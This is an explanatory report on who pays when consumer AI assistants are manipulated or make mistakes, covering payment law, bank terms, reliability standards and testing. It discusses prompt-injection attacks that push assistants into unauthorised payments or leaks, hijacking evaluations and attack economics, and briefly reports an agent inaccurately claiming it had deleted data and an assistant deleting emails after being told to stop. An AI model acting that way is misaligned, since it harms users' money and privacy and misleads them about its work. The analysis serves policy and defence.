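In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it (eCFR). By statute, a consumer who reports such a transfer promptly generally loses no more than $50 (GovInfo).

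The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The definition of an access device published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) includes a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account, so a password counts. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law-firm alert, concludes that the law presumes a payment is authorised when the consumer gave an agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The $25 limit was an instruction to the assistant that the bank never saw.

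Arguing that the exception is about people, and that an assistant isn't a person, probably wouldn't help the user. If the assistant is only a tool, the bank can say that the user made the payment with it. If the company behind the assistant is the "person" who received the card, the exception applies.

A better argument is that the owner of the hostile page initiated the payment by deceiving the assistant, and that the user never gave that owner access to anything. The bank would reply that the assistant made the payment with credentials the user had handed over. The wording of the rule doesn't settle who is right. The user would be in a much stronger position if the attacker had stolen the card number from the assistant and made the payment directly.

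Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for them. According to Mondaq, this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the user may well lose on this point too. But a cardholder can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If the $900 bought a coffee machine, the user may be able to refuse it, in which case the shop would in practice bear the loss.

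People who give an assistant their credit card keep some federal protection if it overspends, because their right to dispute a purchase doesn't depend on showing that it was unauthorised. Douglas Wood, a media and technology attorney, told CBS News that they have none. His claim is roughly right for debit cards and bank transfers, if the user willingly handed over the credentials.

Wood also says the user's only remedy is to cut off the bot, since nobody can sue it. The user could still sue the company that runs it, and Mondaq notes that a platform's compliance with card-network rules doesn't prevent such claims. It is unsettled whether they would succeed. Cutting off the assistant helps with later payments, but under Regulation E the user also has to tell the bank, so disconnecting the account in Muse's settings may not be enough.

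Federal regulators don't seem to have published a position on payments by AI agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that regulators have privately welcomed banks' restrictions on agents and have indicated that the law may need clarifying. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, Regulation E treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide transfers. A company that issues a payment wallet for an assistant might therefore owe users some of a bank's duties, depending on how the wallet works.

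### What the banks' new terms change

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. Wells Fargo allows this, but since 24 November its terms have put the risk on the customer and treated everything an agent does as authorised. JPMorgan will add a similar clause on 1 January 2027. Citi, PNC and Citizens hold customers responsible even if somebody hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

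These clauses change less than the headlines suggest. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a bank can't use a contract to make consumers liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. When a customer willingly shares a password, federal law already puts most of the loss on the customer, and the clauses mainly make that explicit. They matter more when someone hacks the agent. The customer may then have rights that a clause can't remove, but a worried customer might not think to claim them.

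Banks have long treated human helpers in much the same way. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), issued before the bank added its AI section, made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law said otherwise. But a customer can usually recover money from a dishonest bookkeeper, at least in principle, and nobody yet knows how far that is true of the maker of an assistant.

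The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An assistant could move savings from an account paying about 0.1% to one paying 3.3% or more, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year. Their security concern is still reasonable. When an assistant logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't tell it from the customer, so it can't set separate limits for the assistant or keep a separate record of what it did. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is limiting agents while it works out who is liable.

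### The same errand in the EU and the UK

The user has a stronger starting position in Europe. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the UK wrote into its own law before leaving, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If an assistant spends £900 when the user agreed to £25, the user can argue that they never consented to the payment.

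The rules also make the attack harder to carry out. Banks must check a payer's identity with at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone, and make the payer aware of the amount and the recipient, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains. If the bank runs this check on the £900 payment, the user has a chance to refuse it. But the user might complete the check only once, when setting up the assistant, and then let it pay with a stored credential. A customer can also add a shop to a list of trusted recipients, and later payments to it then need no check.

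In those cases the dispute would be about whether the user consented to each payment or to whatever the assistant chose. The bank might also argue that sharing a password was grossly negligent. According to Solicitors Journal, the UK has no specific guidance on liability when an AI agent is involved, so the user's stronger starting point doesn't guarantee a refund.

### Who promises to pay

Meta and OpenAI have said much more about how the safeguards on Muse and dots work than about compensation when those safeguards fail. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a major provider's updated commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Consumer contracts may differ, since consumer law often limits what a company can disclaim. Muse users get guarantees through Link, but these are not a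 general promise to repay money that the assistant should not have spent.

In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection for US cardholders, which would cover purchases that differ from what the cardholder approved. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says American Express is the only card provider offering such protection, but American Express's *The next generation of commerce* describes it as a future benefit.

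The conditions narrow this cover considerably. The assistant must be registered with American Express and send it a record of the purchase the cardholder approved. The cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. If the record showed a $25 limit, the $900 charge would seem clearly covered, and the cover would include other reasonable costs the error caused. American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one, and people like to give assistants this kind of request.

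An American Express executive quoted by Fortune (2026) expects the cost of refunding bad purchases to fall as agents improve, and thinks confident customers will spend more through the company's network. A card company earns money on each purchase, so it can afford to refund a few bad ones. The same reasoning would apply to Meta if it takes a fee on every sale.

To make disputes easier to settle, Visa requires companies that let people order through agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Insurance seems less developed. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to review their policies before an incident, but a household has little to review. Kiplinger advises people to open a separate account with a limited balance and let the assistant use only that account.

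### People who never agreed to anything

Payment rules do not protect a correspondent whose private message an assistant leaks. That person has no contract with the assistant's provider and may never learn of the leak. If they do, they could blame the user, who may have done nothing more careless than connect an inbox. They could also blame the provider, but proving what happened would require the provider to hand over its own records.

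European data-protection law helps somewhat by entitling people to compensation, including for distress, from organisations that break it, but it largely exempts individuals dealing with their own private affairs. A correspondent would therefore probably have to claim against the provider. The United States has no equally general federal law, so a claim there would depend more on the state and on what leaked. Few people in either place would sue over a small loss. In the earlier example, a leak cost 200 correspondents $50 each, or $10,000 in total, but no single person lost enough to hire a lawyer.

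In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by announcing a bill that could make companies civilly and criminally liable when AI agents they build or run hack others. The bill would probably not cover an assistant that forwards a friend's medical news to the wrong person, because that isn't hacking.

Shops are outsiders too, and when a cardholder successfully disputes a purchase, the loss often falls on a shop that shipped the goods in good faith and had no way of knowing about the $25 limit. Shops therefore have a legitimate interest in which assistants they let in.

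### Whether Amazon must let an assistant in

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Amazon also bars Instinct. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta does store them, but says the model never sees them. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), Amazon also argues that shopping agents should need a business's consent before selling its products, as food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally do.

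Amazon has other motives, since it earns much of its profit by showing advertisements to shoppers and is building its own shopping tools. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, and Perplexity says Amazon wants to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

In March 2026, the federal judge hearing Amazon's suit against Perplexity temporarily barred the company's agent, Comet, from Amazon, finding strong evidence that it broke a law against computer hacking. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban. Comet uses Amazon only when a user directs it to, so the court found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in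 September, and Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading it. On 1 December the trial judge cut some of Amazon's claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

The August ruling concerned one hacking law, so Amazon can still block an agent technically or rely on its contract with shoppers. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that this contract binds the customer and not Meta, so a customer who keeps sending Muse to Amazon is the one breaking it.

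The court's reasoning could also work against users. If an assistant's visit to a shop is legally the user's own visit, a bank can more easily argue that the assistant's $900 payment is the user's own payment. But the two questions fall under different laws, so a court could answer them differently.

In banking, a regulator may decide whether assistants get access to accounts. A 2024 CFPB rule would have required banks to share account data with third parties their customers had authorised, but it wouldn't have given assistants a right to move money. A federal court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the bureau is now rewriting it. The open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

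### Provider, user or both

The best reason to make providers pay is that they can do the most to prevent the loss. They train the model, build the limits around it and hold the records of what it did. They can also spread the cost over millions of subscribers, whereas a $900 loss could leave one household short of the rent. Hossain's volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests they saw in an ordinary prompt. Making users pay because they clicked "approve" would therefore often punish them for a mistake most people would make.

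Users still choose what to connect, how precise their instructions are and whether to turn off approval requests, and someone whose losses are fully covered may stop being careful. Some would also claim that the assistant had erred when they only regretted a purchase. Greenwood warns in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* that this "friendly fraud" may thrive while the rules are unclear. Providers facing unlimited claims might raise prices or ask for approval so often that the assistant saved no time.

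A shared scheme could split losses according to what went wrong. In the $900 case, the user might pay the $25 they had agreed to and the provider the other $875, which it could try to recover from whoever ran the hostile page. If the user had set no limit and the assistant had made a reasonable choice, the user would pay. The bank would bear the loss from any payment it let through after the user had told it to stop. Lawmakers could reduce the provider's share if its assistant had passed an independent test.

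Such a scheme depends on proof of what the user asked for. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that in many disputes, who pays will depend on what each side can prove. The provider now holds most of the evidence about its own failures. The scheme would be fairer if the provider had to give the user the full record, and lost the dispute if it couldn't produce one. That would work reasonably well for payments, because a record can show that the assistant spent $900 when the user approved $25. It would be much harder to apply when a user asked for the best deal on running shoes and received a pair they would never have chosen.

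## What reliability standard should apply

Refunds can't undo failures such as leaked messages, so people also have to decide how many failures are acceptable. Some would require that there be no known way to manipulate the assistant. Others would require that it be as reliable as a careful human assistant, or that the typical user be better off overall. A fourth proposal requires only that the provider take reasonable care. A fifth sets a failure limit for each permission, based on how large the harm could be and whether it could be reversed.

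These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same product. Suppose an assistant cancels the right subscription 999 times in 1,000, but researchers have published a web page that tricks it into cancelling the wrong one. Someone who requires that there be no known way to manipulate the assistant would reject it. Someone comparing it with a human helper would probably accept it, as would someone weighing the benefits and harms for a typical user. A separate limit for each permission might let it cancel a gym membership but not the storage plan that holds the family photographs. Under a reasonable-care standard, the answer depends on what the provider did once the page was public.

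### No known way to manipulate the assistant

Once an attack is public, anyone can use it against every copy of the assistant, so further failures are foreseeable. A standard that requires assistants to withstand known attacks doesn't depend on estimating how many criminals will try them, and users can understand it without statistics.

The standard's main fault is that it rewards providers for not testing their products. OpenAI's testers found weaknesses in dots before launch, and Meta paid outsiders for 64 findings about Muse, so both products would fail a standard that an untested assistant would pass. It also treats a trick that adds a limerick to a summary the same as one that sends out bank statements, and it ignores mistakes that involve no attacker.

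Ordinary software wouldn't pass either. Geambasu and colleagues suggest that agents should, at a minimum, fail and be exploited no more often than ordinary software. The comparison makes sense for the subscription errand, because the user could cancel on the gym's website without an assistant. But Geambasu and colleagues don't say how often ordinary software fails or is exploited, and a bank's app is probably much more secure than a gym's website.

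A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. Under this rule, a provider shouldn't widen an assistant's access while an easy, repeatable attack on the assistant remains unfixed. The rule can stop a bad launch, but an assistant that satisfies it may still be unreliable.

### As reliable as a careful human assistant

People already let secretaries and relatives handle their mail, so it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard. Researchers can also measure this human baseline, at least for deception.

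In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an experiment in which the security team at UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and the experiment counted a click as a failure. An email about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, which is close to what a 10% chance of clicking in each email would produce.

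Training barely helped. Employees who saw training material after a click failed, on average, 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw none. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click in a later test, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also found no significant effect of training in a test of 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm. Click rates were 7.0% for easy-to-spot emails and 15.0% for hard ones. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, concluded that people fall for phishing because of inattention rather than lack of knowledge, and that training works mainly as a reminder.

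*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked 12.47% of the time. In the campaigns that recorded it, 2.99% went on to submit their login details, and submitting details is closer to harm than clicking.

The newest AI models appear to do better than the people in these phishing studies. In Anthropic's tests, for example, a single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. But the studies measured busy employees, whereas the standard refers to a careful assistant whose job includes screening mail. The attacks also differ, since an email that fools a nurse may not fool a model, and vice versa.

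The phishing studies also don't measure ordinary mistakes. Few human assistants would keep deleting someone's email after being told three times to stop, or treat two children as one party guest. An AI assistant could resist deception better than people do and still be a worse assistant. A fair human baseline would need error rates for bookings, replies and filing, which none of these studies provides.

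Even with a complete baseline, equal average error rates wouldn't mean equal risk, because people's errors are less correlated than an assistant's. The vacation email fooled 31% of the hospital's staff, and some of the rest could have warned their colleagues. In 36% to 55% of the campaigns in Rozema and Davis's study, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked. Identical copies of an assistant offer little of this protection.

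A second check also helps less when both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. If two people each miss 10% of fraudulent invoices, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is invalid. If two copies of an assistant each missed 10% of fraudulent invoices, and their mistakes overlapped completely, 10% would get past both.

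An employer can also question a human assistant who has done something odd. Users can question an AI assistant too, as Fredrikson recommends, but its answer may be inaccurate. Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe a case in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* in which an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file but not from the conversation it was working from.

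Dismissal also works differently for an AI assistant than for a human one. A user can cancel the subscription, but the replacement may run on the same model and have the same weakness. Cheong and colleagues also point out that people behave carefully partly because their income and reputation are at stake, and that an AI agent has neither to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same problem with financial penalties and informal social sanctions.

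The company behind the assistant does have money and a reputation, and it can pay a far larger claim than a secretary could. But Cheong and colleagues argue that it is hard to prove who caused the harm, because the model's trainer, its host and the product's developer may all have shaped the behaviour. This matters more for a startup that builds on another company's model than for dots, where OpenAI supplies both the model and the product.

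### Worth it for the typical user

The defenders' expected-value test becomes a standard for a whole product when it is applied to the typical user. Unlike the human comparison, it usefully counts what people lose when an assistant is refused access. A mediocre assistant may still be a large improvement for someone whose paperwork would otherwise never get done.

But the typical user can gain while users as a group lose. Suppose 1,000 people each gain $600 a year from an assistant, and 13 of them also lose $50,000 because of it. The gains total $600,000 and the losses $650,000, so the group is worse off by an average of $50 each. The product would still meet the standard, because the typical user is one of the 987 who are $600 better off.

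The average user's gain accounts for rare large losses, which the typical user's gain leaves out. If 1,000 users each gained $600 but 11 of them lost $50,000 each, the losses would total $550,000 and the average gain would be $50. Everyone could receive that $50 if each user paid $550 into a fund that repaid the victims in full. Without such a fund, 989 people keep their $600 and 11 may lose their savings. A positive average is therefore a much better reason to release an assistant when somebody has promised to cover the losses.

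Consumers may also want more than a positive expected benefit, because a product can have one and still make many mistakes a year. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises a report by UK regulators that cites a survey in which 60% of people said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake. People don't always do what they tell a survey, though.

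### Reasonable care by the provider

A reasonable-care standard judges how a provider builds, tests and monitors an assistant, because the provider controls those things but not every outcome. Applying it doesn't require first measuring a very small failure rate. Courts already apply similar standards to many other services.

The UK has taken a step in this direction. According to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, made Meta change its UK terms to require it to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. In the same terms, Meta accepts that Muse's output may be inaccurate and that Muse may not complete actions as intended.

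The main fault of a reasonable-care standard is that a provider could take every reasonable precaution and still offer an assistant that makes a serious mistake every month. A user who knows that the provider was careful still doesn't know whether to connect a bank account. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, has published a discussion of cases where everyone took the relevant precautions and an agent still caused harm in an unexpected way. Participants asked who would bear such a loss. If the law makes people liable only for carelessness, the victim often bears it.

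Nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for an AI agent. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the United States has no single authoritative federal standard of care for AI, so courts will probably piece one together from various sources. Cheong and colleagues explain that licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers have built up a shared idea of competent work for lawyers and surgeons, but that AI agents have no equivalent. Most personal secretaries have no licensing exam either, though courts have had much longer to decide what an employer may expect of them.

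More specific duties would help. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that includes verifying constraints and keeping logs good enough for an investigation. A provider that met it would check a user's $25 limit on a birthday present before the payment went through and keep a record if the check failed. A $900 charge would then be strong evidence of carelessness. These duties are useful alongside a failure limit but can't replace one.

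### A failure limit for each permission

Users decide separately whether an assistant may read, edit, send or pay, so a standard that gives an answer for each permission fits the decisions they make. It also fits how people see the risks. The UK regulators' report found that consumers worry far more about an unauthorised payment that they can't undo than about a bad café recommendation. Consumer Reports, which published *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, surveyed more than 4,000 US adults and found that about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, but only 15% were comfortable with one applying for credit.

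Engineers in other fields also set stricter limits for worse outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an assistant that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average.

To set a limit, a user can start with how much harm would be tolerable in a year. If the user accepts an average of *h* failures a year and the assistant takes *n* actions, the highest acceptable failure rate per action is

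*p* = *h* ÷ *n*

Suppose an assistant takes 200 irreversible actions a year, such as sending messages, and the user accepts a 1% chance that at least one goes badly wrong. For a chance this small, *h* is almost exactly 0.01, so the limit is 0.01 ÷ 200, or 1 serious failure per 20,000 actions. The table repeats the calculation for other permissions. All its numbers are illustrative, and another user might set quite different tolerances.

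| Permission | What counts as a failure | Actions a year | Failures accepted a year | Limit per action (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The assistant omits or misreports a message that matters | 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reversible edits | The user has to find and undo a change | 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Irreversible actions other than payments | A message, disclosure or cancellation goes badly wrong | 200 | 0.01 (a 1% chance) | 1 in 20,000 |
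| Payments | The user loses about $5,000 | 50 | 0.001 (a 0.1% chance) | 1 in 50,000 |

Reading has a stricter limit than editing in this example because a missing message is harder to notice than a misfiled one. The limits for irreversible actions and payments are so strict that a user couldn't tell from experience whether an assistant meets them, and even a company would need a great many trials to find out.

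The limits also depend on how much someone uses the assistant. A person who delegates 2,000 irreversible actions a year instead of 200 needs a failure rate of 1 in 200,000 per action to keep the same 1% yearly risk. If a provider quotes the same per-action failure rate for all users, its heaviest users face the highest yearly risk.

Approval prompts can relax the limit on the model, because the standard applies only to harmful actions that go ahead. At the 76% refusal rate of Hossain's best prompt, an assistant could propose a harmful irreversible action once in about 4,800 and still meet the limit of 1 in 20,000. At the ordinary prompt's 45%, it could propose one in 11,000. Both figures are probably too lenient, since people are likely to refuse less often in real use. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, and that an agent that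 fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

A spending cap can relax the limit much more. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $5,000 costs the user an average of $5 a year. If the assistant could never spend more than $50 at a time, the average loss would be the same with one completely wasted payment every ten years, or 1 in 500 payments at 50 payments a year. The cap makes the acceptable failure rate 100 times higher without any change to the model.

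A trial has shown that a bank can apply such a cap. In November 2026, an agent bought nine mini pizzas from Papa John's in a controlled test run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Lloyds Bank had agreed a maximum spend per transaction and per month, and the agent never received the account's security details. Media Drum World contrasts this with Muse, which pays by card in the UK and has no such cap built in.

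Setting these limits requires a clear definition of failure. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability means little unless it states what counts as a failure, the conditions in which the system will operate, and the evidence. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails, for example, could count as one failure or as hundreds. Pan and colleagues also think that an assistant that stops and asks when it is unsure should count as succeeding. That is reasonable, but an assistant that asked about everything would then never fail, so the standard also needs to limit how often it may ask.

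Grouping tasks by type can mislead too. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives a restaurant reservation as an example of a low-risk task in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), but Jason Yeh's reservation came with a $200 cancellation fee. The limit should therefore depend on how much the user could lose, which software may be able to look up before booking.

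The main problem with this standard is that permissions interact. Shane Mac's two agents might each have stayed within their own limits, but together they published his bank balances. Whoever sets the limits also has to examine what harm an attacker or a mistake could cause with all the permissions combined.

### Why attacks need a different limit

A failure rate per action works for accidents because the assistant's mistakes don't become more frequent when they would do more harm, whereas attacks do. If each hostile email has a 0.2% chance of success, someone who receives 100 a year has an 18% risk of at least one successful attack that year, compared with 0.4% for someone who receives two, even though the assistant is equally good at resisting each email.

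Suppose a criminal spends $50,000 developing an email that works on one assistant in 1,000, and delivers 100,000 copies before the provider blocks it. About 100 people fall victim. If each loses $200, the criminal takes $20,000 and ends up $30,000 behind. If each loses $1,000, the criminal makes a profit of $50,000 and will probably try again. An attack success rate measured while assistants can reach little of value may therefore be a poor guide to the risk once they can make payments.

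One replacement is a requirement that finding a working attack cost more than the attack can bring in. Researchers could estimate this cost from the time and money that skilled testers need. The $90,000 that Meta paid for one working attack on Muse is a crude clue, since it reflects what the finding was worth to Meta, not what it cost to produce. The cost could also fall quickly as attackers use AI to write and test their emails. And some attackers aren't seeking a profit, such as a stalker who may spend months on one inbox to learn where an ex-partner lives.

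The other replacement is a limit on the loss that a successful attack could cause. If a bank lets an assistant spend no more than $300 a month, a thief can't take more than that in a month, however clever the attack. Setting this limit doesn't require predicting what criminals will do, so it is the better basis for a household's decision. It still depends on the bank's software enforcing the cap, and NebuSec's attack on Muse showed that such barriers can have flaws.

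The harm from leaked private information has no such cap, since the owner may never get the information back. A provider could still limit how much an attacker can reach, for example by letting the assistant read only the last month's mail instead of ten years of it. Leaking even one message can sometimes do too much harm, and people with such messages in their inbox may be better off not connecting it.

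Even a small maximum loss per user can add up to a large total. An attack that took $300 from each of 10 million users would take $3 billion. The provider therefore also needs to limit how many accounts an attack could reach before somebody stops it.

### Who should set the limits

Users know best how much a failure would hurt them, so they are well placed to choose between a $50 cap and a $500 one. But they can't measure failure rates themselves, and they shouldn't be the only ones to decide how much risk to take with other people's messages.

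Providers have the reliability measurements, and OpenAI already applies its own standard, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short. However, Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute for AI research, warns that companies may steer agents towards their own interests and that nothing currently requires them to disclose these conflicts of interest. For example, a company that earns a fee on each purchase has a reason to tolerate more wrong purchases than its users would.

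Banks and shops can set limits on their side of the account, where a manipulated assistant can't change them. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes how Europe's digital identity wallet could carry proof of an agent's spending caps, permitted actions and expiry date for shops to check. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) suggests that a retailer might let an agent look up an order but not request a refund. But banks and shops have commercial reasons to keep agents out, and a bank has little reason to consider what leaks from an inbox.

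Regulators can consider the people everyone else overlooks, as well as the total harm. If 10 million users each accepted a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure, about 100,000 of them would suffer one every year. A government might find that result unacceptable even if each user's choice was reasonable.

So far, UK regulators have not set acceptable failure rates. In a joint letter of 16 November 2026, they told ministers that they expect firms to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess the product when it changes. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta declined the FCA's suggestion to test Muse in the same kind of controlled trial as the pizza order. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said that such tests normally take weeks or months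 to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta says it has engaged constructively with regulators.

The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on technical standards for AI agents in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Consumer Reports has published nine principles for AI in consumer finance and written evaluation procedures for them. One principle is that the AI should work consistently, "especially when the stakes are highest".

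Regulators could set minimum standards for preventing leaks and other irreversible harm, and require providers to disclose their failure rates. Banks could enforce payment caps, and users could choose stricter limits than regulators require. If users can also choose looser limits, the rules should allow it only where they would bear the loss themselves.

### Whether vulnerable users need a stricter standard

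Hydari and colleagues found that most repeat clicking on phishing emails reflected lasting differences between people rather than the effect of earlier mistakes. A standard based on the average user would therefore leave the same people exposed repeatedly. Some of them may also be less able to afford a loss, or find it harder to check what an assistant has done.

Compensation may not make up for this. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the law firm AWO. They examined four scenarios, some chosen because the users would be vulnerable, and struggled to find an effective legal route to redress in any of them. The analysis covered AI assistants more broadly, including one for mental wellbeing, so it doesn't show how a claim over a wrong payment would end.

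A stricter standard could also do harm. If providers had to refuse accounts to people with failing sight or poor memory, they would shut out some of those with the most to gain. They would also have to collect more sensitive information to identify these people.

Limiting how much vulnerable users can lose would be better than restricting who may use an assistant. If losing $500 would hurt one user as much as losing $5,000 would hurt another, the first can have the same assistant with a tenth of the spending cap. Providers could set low caps and delay large payments by default for everyone, and let users change these settings, so nobody would have to declare a disability to be protected. A fraudster might still persuade someone to raise the cap. Requiring a relative's confirmation would make that harder, but it would also give the relative some control over the person's money.

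## What tests or certification would show readiness

A limit of one serious failure per 20,000 irreversible actions is useful only if someone can test whether an assistant meets it. The obvious test is to give the assistant many tasks and count the failures.

### What a clean record proves

If an assistant completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. This 3/*n* rule follows from the chance that an assistant with failure rate *p* passes all *n* trials, which is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A clean record would therefore occur less than one time in 20 if the true rate were above 3/*n*.

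To show that an assistant meets the 1 in 20,000 limit, a tester needs 60,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 95,000, and with two failures it rises to about 126,000. The same illustrative limits give these numbers for other permissions:

| Permission | Illustrative limit | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible edits | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Payments, with a $50 cap on each | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
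| Reading mail | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Irreversible actions other than payments | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Payments that could lose $5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |

The $50 cap limits the user's loss and also makes the assistant 100 times easier to test.

A large company could afford to run 60,000 trials, which would cost about $10,800 at the 18 cents per task that Stanley and colleagues measured for an unprotected assistant. Judging the results is harder, because a person spending a minute on each would need 1,000 hours, and a language model would make mistakes.

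The trials also have to resemble real use. Summer Yue's assistant worked for weeks on a practice inbox that was too small to trigger the step that later lost her instruction, and another 60,000 trials on that inbox wouldn't have revealed the problem. Repeating 200 tasks 300 times each has the same weakness, because it provides little evidence of how the assistant handles other tasks.

### Why the rule fails against attackers and after updates

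The 3/*n* rule assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones, but an attacker looks for a case unlike those already tested, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive attacker did.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, also measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five attacks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average they succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. Attacks that the testers developed on office tasks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but a test that allows one attempt per attack would still understate the risk.

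A test by skilled attackers is better evidence, and it measures the effort they put in. If 20 testers, each paid $1,000 a day, attack an assistant for 20 working days and find nothing, the unsuccessful test has cost $400,000. This suggests that a working attack is expensive to find, which helps in judging whether criminals could profit from one, though another tester might still find one.

A clean record also loses much of its value when the assistant changes. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, lists changes that should prompt a new assessment. They include a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and changes to the assistant's memory. By that list, consumer assistants would need constant retesting. For example, dots gained nearly 100 new connections a day in the autumn,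 if OpenAI's counts at launch and in December measure the same thing.

Memory also makes each user's assistant different. Tests usually start with the assistant's memory empty, but an assistant in use may have months of saved notes, some of them from strangers' emails.

### AIUC-1, the main certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup that wrote the submission, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, the company's founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, which researches AI safety. Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors, which would matter if AIUC ever certified an Anthropic assistant.

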